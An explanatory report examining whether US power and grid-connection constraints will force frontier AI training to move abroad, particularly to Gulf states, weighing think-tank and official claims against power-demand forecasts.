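# Whether US Power Constraints Force Frontier AI Training Abroad

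## How an AI data center gets its electricity

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and companies choose sites mainly by where they can get that much power. Some officials, companies and analysts argue that the United States cannot connect or permit enough electricity in time, so training the most capable models will have to move to energy-rich countries, especially the Gulf monarchies. Much of the disagreement is about how soon a given site can have power and which study, permit or piece of equipment is delaying it.

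### Power and energy

Power is a rate; energy is what the rate adds up to over time. Engineers give a data center's power in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), and 1 GW is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. They give energy in watt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW without a pause uses, in a year:

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh)

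The United States used 4,195 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on figures from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. That is an average draw of about 479 GW. One such site would account for about 0.2% of the country's annual use.

Lines, transformers and power plants have to handle peak demand, which can be well above the average. Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, or 1 GW on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and power behind AI. The city's peak is closer to 1.7 GW, according to a comparison in Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). A region can therefore have spare energy over the year and still run short of power for a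 few hours in August.

Announced gigawatts are also not always comparable, because some companies count only the power of the computers. The whole facility needs 20–50% more for cooling and other overhead, according to Epoch AI's figures for 99 large sites, so a "1 GW data center" may need a grid connection of 1.2 to 1.5 GW if the figure covers only the computers. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so a facility with 1 GW of total capacity probably uses 5.3 to 7 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh if it ran at full capacity all year.

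### From a site to running chips

One example is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI is to train new models. The developer, Crusoe, started with 875 acres and planned to reach 1.2 GW two years after breaking ground.

A city or county usually decides whether its zoning allows a data center and issues the building permits. If the developer wants its own generators, it also needs an air permit, normally from a state agency applying federal law. The federal Clean Air Act sets stricter permit requirements for facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI estimates that diesel generators at gigawatt scale could pass that threshold within hours. Developers therefore keep diesel for emergencies, and those who want to run on their own power mostly burn natural gas.

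Next, the developer seeks a contract to buy electricity from the local utility or, in some states, a competing retail supplier. State regulators, usually called public utility commissions, oversee the terms on which utilities sell. They worry that a utility will build lines for a customer that never arrives. Virginia addresses this risk by requiring data centers to post collateral up front and commit to a minimum level of demand. *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recommends that other states do the same.

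Meanwhile, engineers add the new customer to a computer model of the grid at its hours of highest demand, look for lines or transformers that would overload, and price the upgrades. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the customer sees the estimate, decides whether to go on, gets a second quote for the physical connection, and decides again before signing an agreement. The utility starts work on the upgrades only after the agreement is signed. The study, the approval and this construction are together called interconnection.

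The site connects to the grid through a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the buildings can use. Regulators call a site this big a large load, meaning a single customer whose demand is big enough to need its own grid study. The threshold is unsettled. The Energy Department proposed 20 MW, as summarized in *Docket No. RM26-4-000* from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC, which regulates interstate transmission, has since leaned toward 50 MW. Abilene at full size is 24 times the higher figure.

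Developers construct the buildings at the same time, which is often quicker. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates 18 to 24 months for construction, against four to five years for the grid connection. Chips go in last. The computers are by far the largest item in the budget, so developers don't want them sitting unused while a transformer is on order. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, so these buildings need liquid cooling. Developers switch a campus on in stages. Abilene had 0.3 GW running by April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The industry calls the time from a project's approval to its first running chips "time to power".

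Grid operators, utilities, and federal and state regulators share authority over connecting an American data center to the grid, and no single official can order it. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale market across many utilities' territories. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC; another, ERCOT, covers most of Texas. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities do this job themselves. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claims exclusive authority over how transmission companies study service for large loads. It leaves states in charge of the terms of retail sales, the choice of who may sell, and the siting and construction of the data center. Wholesale sales inside ERCOT do not count as interstate commerce, so the country's best-known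 AI campus, which is there, is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

PJM wanted to be able to curtail large customers (cut their supply temporarily) if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, 2026, partly because it intruded on the states' authority, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

### Two queues

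In the power industry, "the interconnection queue" usually means the line of proposed power plants waiting to connect to the grid, and data centers wait in a separate queue.

A company that wants to build a power plant in PJM's region applies to PJM, which studies applications in batches. Each batch goes through three rounds of analysis, each with a decision point, followed by negotiation of a final agreement. A company that wants to connect a data center applies to the owner of the local transmission lines, which follows its own procedures. PJM then runs additional studies. As of June 2026, PJM's tariff, the rulebook it files with the federal regulator (FERC), had no study rules specific to large loads. FERC thought this was probably unlawful and suggested that such studies should take 60 to 90 days.

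Power plants and data centers also differ in who pays for their grid upgrades. In PJM, a plant developer pays the full cost of the upgrades its project requires. When a transmission owner's local planning identifies upgrades for a new data center, customers throughout that owner's zone pay for them through their rates, and customers in other zones help pay for larger regional projects. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Virginia's Dominion zone, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

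Public debate often confuses the queue for power plants with the queue for data centers. The Works in Progress essay is about why data centers cannot connect to the grid, but its headline numbers, a median wait of under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, are for power plants. For data centers, it gives a queue size of 143.5 GW in ERCOT in October 2025, on a grid whose record demand was 85.9 GW. That total is not a forecast of demand, because developers request connections for the same project in several places to see which utility answers first, and many requests come from people with no customer yet.

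However, a delay in one queue can cause problems in the other. A data center may get its substation on time while the region lacks the power plants to serve it at peak demand, because those plants are still waiting to connect. PJM now proposes to study both kinds of request together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

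### Power made on site

A data center can also generate its own electricity. Behind-the-meter power is electricity that the site generates for its own use without passing it through the public grid. The name refers to the utility's meter. Bridge power is on-site generation used until the grid connection is ready. A gas plant behind the meter can be either bridge power or a permanent supply.

xAI's data center in Memphis is the standard example of a bridge. When it opened in 2024 it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site, with a plan to switch to grid power once the transmission upgrades were finished and keep the turbines for emergencies. The company had the first 140 MW of data center running in 122 days, as Ostrovsky notes. Abilene followed the same order, gas first and grid later. Works in Progress calls off-grid supply a temporary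 solution, on the grounds that grid power is more reliable and on average cheaper.

Regulators use a third term, co-located load, for a data center that connects on the power plant's side of the plant's grid connection. This is not the same as leaving the grid, because the plant may still sell power to the grid and the data center may still draw power from it. FERC is writing separate rules for co-located load in PJM.

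### Training, inference and distance

During training, a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data. Frontier training produces the most capable models of the day, using very large numbers of chips working together. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier run at around 10^26 calculations, and the chips need high, sustained power throughout. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do work. A chatbot reply takes roughly 10^14 calculations, so one training run takes about as many calculations as a trillion replies.

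The final training run accounted for under a quarter of research and development computing at each of the three developers that Epoch AI examined (OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models. A claim that training has to move abroad could therefore mean one enormous run or the whole research effort behind it, and the two need quite different amounts of power.

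Neither training nor inference has to happen near users. No one is waiting for a reply while a model trains. Epoch AI finds that distance hardly matters for inference either, because a signal takes only about 12.5 milliseconds to cover the 2,500 km from Texas to New York and about 50 milliseconds to cover the 10,000 km to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may be exceptions.

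Training chips must exchange data with one another, which favors putting them in one place, but developers can also link several sites by fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Abu Dhabi is therefore technically as good a place to train a model as Abilene, and so is any part of the United States with a gas pipeline and a county willing to host a data center.

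### From flat demand to late 2026

US electricity demand rose just 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, then 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, with data centers driving the increase, according to EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026). The latest official forecast is for growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, as reported in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026 and 2027* (2026). Growth varies by region, and in February the EIA expected demand on Texas's ERCOT grid to grow by about 10% a year through 2027.

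In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including plans for a very large campus in Abu Dhabi. The same month, Saudi Arabia's crown prince set up HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company that is now expanding its data centers toward a gigawatt (Soliman, 2026, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*).

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider rules for connecting large loads faster. FERC responded on June 18, 2026 by ordering six regional grid operators to reform their rules or justify them, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*. The major operators filed their proposals on November 16.

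In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the war in Iran and a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the global AI computing buildout, but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Six months later EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) still assumed that oil flows from the Middle East would be constrained through the end of the year, with tankers moving through the strait in convoys, and cited attacks on a Saudi pipeline. It forecast that US natural gas would average $3.48 per million British thermal units in 2026, five cents less than in 2025.

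## The argument that American AI needs Gulf energy

The necessity claim is that the United States cannot keep pace in AI without power located abroad, chiefly in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, worded it most strongly. In a report from November 2025 or later, it wrote that the United States "requires the GCC's energy and capital" to build new computing capacity. The GCC, or Gulf Cooperation Council, consists of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Most similar warnings are weaker, and several come from people who wanted companies to build in the United States.

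### Five premises

The claim follows only if all of these are true:

1. Frontier training will need several gigawatts per developer by 2030. If a few hundred megawatts turn out to be enough, each run fits into an ordinary large US site. The country might still run short of power for inference, but that would be no reason to move training.
2. The US grid cannot supply that power in time. If it can, developers have no power-related reason to leave, and any case for the Gulf has to be about money, customers or diplomacy.
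3. Nothing else at home can fill the gap, whether gas turbines on site, flexible demand, nuclear plants or federal land. If something can, the grid is still slow, but a developer can get around it without leaving the country.
4. The Gulf can supply the power, and sooner. Otherwise the United States has a shortage that moving to the Gulf doesn't fix.
5. Power is the binding constraint, meaning that more power would lead to more AI computing while more chips or money alone would not. If chips are scarcer, a campus in Abu Dhabi fills up with chips that would otherwise have run in Texas, and the total stays the same.

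Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. The premises aren't really independent, since a shortage of transformers, for example, would delay both grid power and some of the alternatives to it. But a person can find every premise plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

Public debate mostly concerns the grid. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology policy, raised the point about chips in a critique of the May 2025 Gulf deals. It asked what would have happened to those chips without the deals, and whether American companies would really have been unable to power them.

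### Three meanings of "force"

People who say that power constraints will "force" training abroad may have quite different situations in mind.

The most literal version of the argument is that getting enough power in the United States is physically impossible. For example, a developer that needs 5 GW by 2030 might be unable to get it there at any price, whether from the grid, from its own turbines or from several sites linked by fiber. Establishing this would require checking the candidate sites and the order books for turbines and transformers, and finding no way to supply that much power in time. A single American project of that size, running on time, would refute the claim.

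In a weaker sense, American AI needs Gulf energy if building at home is possible but too slow to keep pace with a rival. Suppose the American site opens in 2030, while a Chinese developer has an equivalent one in 2028 and the Gulf could also have had one ready in 2028. Supporting the claim would take opening dates for all three, counted from the same starting point, and some reason to think the United States would lose its lead because of a two-year gap. *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that China brought over 400 GW of power onto its grid in 2024, against several dozen in the United States. That is good evidence that China builds power plants faster, but much weaker evidence that Chinese developers will train bigger models, because they also need chips. The Middle East Institute itself wrote that China could not yet produce or deploy advanced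 chips at gigawatt scale.

In its weakest sense, the claim that American AI needs Gulf energy means that building at home is less profitable. If a company could have chips running in Abu Dhabi after 22 months but in Texas only after 24, building in Texas would lose it two months of revenue. Company accounts would show how much profit is at stake, but without them a financial model can give a rough answer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated that a data center in the UAE would be worth about 3.5% more over its life than the same one in the United States, before counting the effects of the Iran war. A company might well move for that gain, but a government could offset it with a tax break or forbid the move.

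Companies can also respond to much gentler pressure. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported in late 2024 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed building data centers with the UAE and turned to American sites only after officials in Washington expressed concern. He could not have made that choice if building in the United States had been physically impossible.

### Who has said what

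In 2024 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the US Energy Department, warned that some companies were looking at foreign sites in case they could not get American power soon enough. The board was reporting what companies were considering, and companies that want faster grid connections have an obvious reason to mention that they might leave. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) repeats the warning without its date, so readers could easily mistake it for a new one.

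The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the argument most fully in October 2024. It expected the largest training clusters to need about 5 GW by 2030. It estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need over 130 GW of additional power by then, while US generation would grow by only 30 GW, much of it solar and wind that cannot run a data center around the clock. If these trends continued, it wrote, most of the new computing capacity "will need to be built outside of the United States."

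The Institute then extended the argument to training. It expected companies to split AI computing about evenly between training and inference, which on its figures would mean about 65 GW for training. Even if all 30 GW of new American power went to training, it would cover less than half of that. The Institute concluded that most training "may still need to happen outside the U.S." unless generation grew faster.

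This sum mistakenly compares world demand with American supply. Some of the 130 GW is for data centers that Chinese or European companies would build at home in any case. The relevant figure is the power American developers need for frontier training, which Anthropic put at 20 to 25 GW in 2028. At the Institute's rate of 5 GW a year, the United States would add about 20 GW between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. That is roughly enough for frontier training alone, but it would leave nothing for new factories or inference, and the problem of solar and wind remains. The Institute's figures therefore show a serious shortage without showing that most American frontier training has to move abroad.

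The Institute didn't think so either. Its statement that powering multiple new gigawatt-scale American clusters before 2030 "will not be possible" applied to grid power, on the path the country was then following. It recommended that data centers generate their own power on site, and it proposed "Special Compute Zones" inside the United States for clusters of at least 5 GW. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that the country could probably build only a few 5 GW data centers by 2030, even with government help. But only a handful of American companies compete at the frontier, so a few sites of that size would meet much of their need.

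RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, has changed its wording of this warning several times. In January 2025 it published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. In its summary, quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, RAND warned that failing to fix the bottlenecks "may compel U.S. companies to relocate AI infrastructure abroad". A RAND newsletter that February also used "may".

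A September 2025 RAND commentary said that without reliable and affordable power, moving abroad "becomes more appealing". It also made a stronger claim, that better use of the existing grid would "delay the necessity of sourcing power from outside the United States". Read literally, this means that the United States will eventually need power from abroad. The commentary based its concern on an estimate that AI's needs alone "may well exceed" the grid's net available capacity by 2030, and it listed tens of gigawatts that the United States could free up by then. RAND's 2026 brief *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* was more hopeful and said that domestic reforms could "materially expand" the power available if policymakers acted quickly.

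When the Gulf deals were announced in May 2025, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) defended them in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an article for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and individual data centers. They wrote that the Gulf states were becoming trusted partners "just as U.S. data-center grids hit their physical limits", and that the deals would relieve bottlenecks such as power. This comes close to saying that the US grid cannot meet demand, but they did not claim that American developers had no alternative, and they gave at least as much weight to Gulf money.

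A little over 6 GW of data centers are forecast to be operating in the Middle East by 2030, with room for more. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses SemiAnalysis data to estimate that over 80 GW of capacity in development could come online in the United States by the same year. Even if half of those American projects fail, the rest would be more than six times the Middle Eastern total. On these numbers, the Gulf is a useful addition, but it's hard to see how American AI as a whole could depend on it.

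The Middle East Institute's report also claims that the United States needs Gulf energy, saying that domestic construction alone "cannot meet the scale or pace" of AI's electricity demand. But it expects the six Gulf states to host only 5–10% of new AI chips worldwide over the next decade, and it recommends that the United States expand its own supply at the same time. Its main evidence of an American shortfall is how much more capacity China is adding. That comparison is relevant to competition with China, but showing that the Gulf is necessary would also require comparing how soon American and Gulf sites could open.

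### How officials defended the deals

The Trump administration negotiated the May 2025 agreements, but its officials talked mostly about markets and China rather than the need for Gulf energy.

The US Department of Commerce (2025) presented the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi as a place for "regional compute with the ability to serve the Global South". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centers and sell "American-managed cloud services throughout the region", according to TechRepublic's *In ‘Major Milestone,’ US and UAE Team Up for World’s Largest AI*. Serving nearby customers mainly requires inference rather than training.

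In *Nvidia CEO Slams US Chip Rules, Trump’s AI Advisor Discusses Action Plan* (2025), Bloomberg asked Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who helped negotiate the deals, why the United States should not keep all of the capacity at home. Krishnan replied that the Gulf states would match their investment with an equal buildout in the United States, and that allies who could not buy American technology would "go look elsewhere". He did not mention a shortage of American power. In another interview that week, he described Gulf demand as mostly for inference, not for training new models, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025).

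The promise to match investment weakens the argument that these deals show the United States needs Gulf energy. If the United States can power an extra 5 GW to match Abu Dhabi's 5 GW, it could presumably have powered the original 5 GW itself. The promise is compatible with a need for Gulf energy only if the United States can power 5 more gigawatts but not 10.

In July 2025 the Energy Department warned that "absent decisive intervention" the grid would be unable to meet projected demand from data centers and industry, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. But the department wanted that intervention at home. In Abu Dhabi that April, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had said that the United States and the UAE both had enormous capacity to expand energy production, according to The National's *Expect massive UAE investments in US, says American Energy Secretary* (2025). The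 Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University interpreted the deals as a bet that letting American companies compete with Chinese rivals in the Gulf and beyond would bring enough revenue and innovation to justify the risk of losing technology to adversaries.

### The case for building at home

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against building AI clusters in the Gulf in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", a year before the deals. He expected even larger clusters than the Institute for Progress did, but thought American natural gas could power them. He saw the obstacles as permitting rules and climate commitments, which the country could choose to change, and thought that putting the most important clusters in Middle Eastern autocracies would be a serious security mistake.

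In July 2025, Anthropic explicitly rejected the necessity claim. Some people, it wrote, think that regulation and construction delays make it impossible to build enough in the United States, and "we disagree." But it expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, and it said that the country was not on track to meet AI's needs by 2028. Sites due to open that year would need their approvals by 2026, a deadline that has now almost passed. Anthropic still argued that the federal government could help, because existing law already lets the executive branch speed up permits, power lines and grid connections. Anthropic would benefit from those measures, so it has an interest in saying that they would work.

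Turk (2025), a former deputy energy secretary, told a House committee that hosting as many AI data centers as possible in the United States, especially for cutting-edge training, was "both an economic and national security imperative". That is a reason to want the data centers at home, but it doesn't show whether the country can power them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to remove delays at home, but they also write that no democracy, "not even the United States", could build all of the world's AI infrastructure by itself. They propose a coalition of democracies to build it. The world's AI infrastructure is much larger than what American frontier training requires, so one can accept their point and still think that the training runs can be done in the United States.

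Nearly everyone on both sides of this debate thinks that frontier training will need gigawatts and that the grid is currently too slow to supply them. They disagree over whether the United States can find another way to supply the power in time. The Institute for Progress and Anthropic both thought it could if the government acted. Quoting only their warnings makes it seem that they thought this was impossible, when they meant that it wouldn't happen under current policy.

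### From "abroad" to "the Gulf"

If American developers did have to build abroad, Canada, Finland or Brazil would serve them as well as Abu Dhabi, provided they could supply the power. The Institute for Progress's first example of a company looking abroad involved Brazil, where Scala, a US-owned data center firm, pitched a 5 GW campus in September 2024 for AI work that it said the United States could not power.

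Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared ten countries and ranked the United States second, behind the UAE. When they added a year's delay to American projects, the United States fell to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. So even in a scenario where American delays get much worse, all three of the countries that overtake the United States are outside the Gulf. (Saudi Arabia was not among the ten, and Finland was the only Nordic country.)

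Supporters of the Gulf give some specific reasons for choosing it. Fist pointed out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have a record of building power plants quickly, with experienced suppliers and lighter permitting. The Center on Global Energy Policy noted that the UAE can expand gas, nuclear and solar power together. It estimated that the 5 GW campus would need about a billion cubic feet of gas a day, a tenth of what Abu Dhabi's gas company now supplies. Patel and colleagues ruled out Europe because of power shortages and slow permitting. That is fair for much of the continent, but it doesn't fit Finland's high ranking and has no bearing on Canada.

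Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists sovereign wealth among the Gulf's attractions, alongside cheap energy and permissive siting rules. Gulf money is a real advantage, but developers can also use it to build in the United States, for example on a gas plant in Pennsylvania. Under the Saudi agreement, the developer DataVolt was to invest $20 billion in American data centers, and a unit of the Emirati company G42 already had sites in Texas and New York by May 2025.

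The best reason to single out the Gulf may be the size of the data centers it can host. The Carnegie comparison is for a 100 MW data center, which it describes as no longer big enough for frontier training, and a country that can connect 100 MW in two years may not manage 5 GW in one place. Abu Dhabi had already broken ground on the first gigawatt of its campus by May 2025. Finland, Canada and Brazil would have to show that they could match that, and Scala's campus in Brazil was only a proposal. But the Abu Dhabi campus would have to open on schedule in a region where Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in March 2026. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a prolonged war, with a year's delay and higher building and insurance costs, the UAE dropped from first place to sixth.

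## How much power frontier training will need by 2030

In early 2025, the largest training runs each drew 100 to 150 MW. The first premise of the claim that US power constraints force training abroad is that each leading developer will need several gigawatts by 2030, which would require power needs to about double every year. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, and Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest single run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The range comes from estimates of three growth rates.

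### From computing to power

Developers have used about four times as much computing each year for their largest runs since 2018, because models trained with more computing have kept getting better. Power has grown more slowly. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, and developers let runs last longer, which spreads the same energy over more days and lowers the power needed at any moment. EPRI therefore divides the growth in computing by the other two rates:

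growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If computing grows 4 times a year, runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27 times a year. That is close to the 2.2 that EPRI found in the record of actual training runs. Starting from 120 MW in 2025, five years at 2.2 gives:

120 MW × 2.2⁵ = 120 MW × 51.5 ≈ 6.2 GW

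Small changes in the growth rate make a big difference over five years. The last column below shows how fast computing would have to grow to produce each rate if run length and efficiency grow as above.

| Yearly growth in power | Increase over five years | Largest run in 2030 | Yearly growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 19 times | 2.3 GW | 3.2 times |
| 2.2 times | 52 times | 6.2 GW | 3.9 times |
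| 2.5 times | 98 times | 11.7 GW | 4.4 times |

EPRI's central estimate is that the power needed for frontier training will grow by a factor of 2.6 a year, with a likely range of 2.2 to 2.9. The central estimate is faster than the historical rate, mainly because EPRI expects run length to grow by only 10–20% a year. Many recent runs took around 100 days. A developer that trains for much longer risks losing to a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, and finishes at the same time. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, though possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029.

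Once run length stops growing, developers can add chips faster or accept slower growth in computing. EPRI's central estimate assumes they add chips faster. Cost is a reason to doubt that assumption. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. EPRI also considers growth at the top of its range less likely to be achievable.

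The efficiency estimate is also uncertain. Efficiency improved 26% a year across 47 chips released since 2010, but 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips. EPRI averages these to 33% and adds a faster case of 52%, in which developers also switch to less precise arithmetic, which further doubles the calculations per watt over five years. However, a developer with more efficient chips may train a bigger model on the same power. The formula treats its three inputs as independent, although EPRI acknowledges that they aren't.

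Growth in computing matters most, and there are some signs that it could slow. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before, until GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing used by the largest training run grows fourfold a year, that run will take up a rising share of the world's chips. This can continue for some years, because the largest run in 2025 used only about 1% of AI power worldwide, but not indefinitely.

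### Checking the forecast against 2026

If power for the largest run had grown 2.2 times a year from 120 MW in early 2025, it would have been nearly 400 MW by August 2026. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database of models, still put the largest known run at only "over one hundred megawatts". This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers disclose little about recent models and the data lag behind runs in progress.

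Data centers are easier to track, since satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single AI site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3x per year. Counting only the power for computers, the record rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI now puts the largest site at 1,246 MW. The trend matches EPRI's forecast well, but it rests on only six records.

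The largest site due in 2028, in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is roughly half of what the trend implies for that date. Including planned sites in the trend lowers the growth rate to 1.5 times a year. If the record capacity kept growing at that rate after the Wisconsin site, the largest site would have about 4.4 GW for its computers at the start of 2030. If it grew 2.3 times a year from June 2026, the largest site would have about 18 GW, more than twice the capacity of the largest US power plant. Epoch AI warns that its projections are too few and too uncertain to show that a slowdown is coming.

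A site's size also doesn't show how big a training run is, because a developer may divide a campus among several jobs or link several campuses for one. But the planned sites are consistent with EPRI's estimate of 1 to 2 GW for the largest run in 2028. They are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation that a single run would need a 5 GW data center that year. Even with cooling included, the Wisconsin site would probably have less than 3 GW.

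In July 2026, Ostrovsky still estimated that frontier training would need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. A need of 4 to 6 GW looks more likely, given the cost of a 10 GW run and the smaller sites planned for 2028. The first premise is therefore probably true for the largest run. But if training power grows only 1.8 times a year, the largest run in 2030 would need about 2.3 GW, and the Wisconsin campus could host it.

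### Power per chip

Companies often announce chips rather than gigawatts, so it helps to know how much power each chip needs. Abilene had about 211 MW for its computers in December 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that their computing capacity equaled about 250,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Each of Abilene's newer GB200 chips does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, so the site had about 100,000 of them:

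211 MW ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 2.1 kilowatts per chip

Cooling and other overhead add 20–40%, which brings the total to between 2.5 and 3 kilowatts per chip. The full campus is planned to use 1.2 GW for 400,000 chips, or 3 kilowatts each, which is consistent with this estimate. Chips use about 40% of a data center's power, and the rest goes to other server parts, networking and cooling.

At 3 kilowatts per chip, 1 GW runs about 330,000 chips, and a 6 GW training run would need 2 million. Later chips will probably draw more power. The projection of 9 GW for the leading supercomputer in 2030 was based on 2 million chips, or 4.5 kilowatts each. Those chips would also do far more calculations, so they can use less energy per calculation even though each chip draws more power.

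### One run, all AI and all data centers

Some forecasts cover a single training run, others all AI data centers, and others every data center, including those that store photos or process payments. They also differ in whether they count total capacity or the capacity added in a year. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., SemiAnalysis, June 2026) forecasts demand from all US data centers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) published a worldwide forecast in November 2026, according to the news outlet Asianet Newsable.

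| Forecast | What it covers | Figure for 2030 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, August 2025 | Largest single training run | 4–16 GW | Peak power of one run |
| EPRI, August 2025 | US AI data centers | Over 50 GW | Total capacity |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | US AI data centers, if trends continue | 100 GW | Total demand |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 | All US data centers | 84 GW | Probably added in that year |
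| IEA, November 2026 | All data centers worldwide | 1,000 TWh | Energy used in that year |

EPRI's figure for all US AI now looks too low. EPRI assumed that AI data centers worldwide had about 10 GW of capacity in 2025, half of it in the United States. But Epoch AI later estimated that running every AI chip sold through the end of that year would take about 30 GW. If half of those chips are in the United States and capacity grows 64% a year, one of the rates EPRI considered, the country would have about 108 GW by the end of 2029, close to Ostrovsky's 100 GW.

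Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe the US data center buildout as going "from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". These are probably yearly additions, because SemiAnalysis also expects the market for on-site power equipment at data centers to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. That would be hard to reconcile with all US data centers adding only 84 GW over the whole period. With steady growth between the two figures, additions from 2026 through 2030 would total about 240 GW, equal to half of the country's average electricity use in 2025. CSIS, using data from the same firm, estimated that only a little over 80 GW of projects could come online by 2030, so the SemiAnalysis figure is better read as demand than as a prediction of what will be running.

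The IEA's 1,000 TWh is an average of 114 GW for all the world's data centers. Our World in Data describes a scenario in which data centers use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and AI accounts for about half of that use. Half of the IEA's total would be an average of 57 GW. At the usual 60–80% use of capacity, this would require 71 to 95 GW of AI data centers worldwide, less than Ostrovsky expects in the United States alone. The IEA's figure is lower partly because it accounts for slow grid connections and equipment shortages, so it can't show that there will be enough power to meet demand.

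In January 2025, RAND projected that AI data centers worldwide would need 327 GW in 2030. RAND reached this widely quoted figure by extending the growth in chip production. It isn't an estimate of US demand, so comparing it with US supply repeats the mistake the Institute for Progress made with its 130 GW figure.

### Why a national shortage may spare training

Training uses only part of the power that AI data centers need. The best current evidence on the split is for OpenAI, the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing in gigawatts over several years. OpenAI's capacity tripled from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and again to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training, a smaller share than in 2024, and half for inference.

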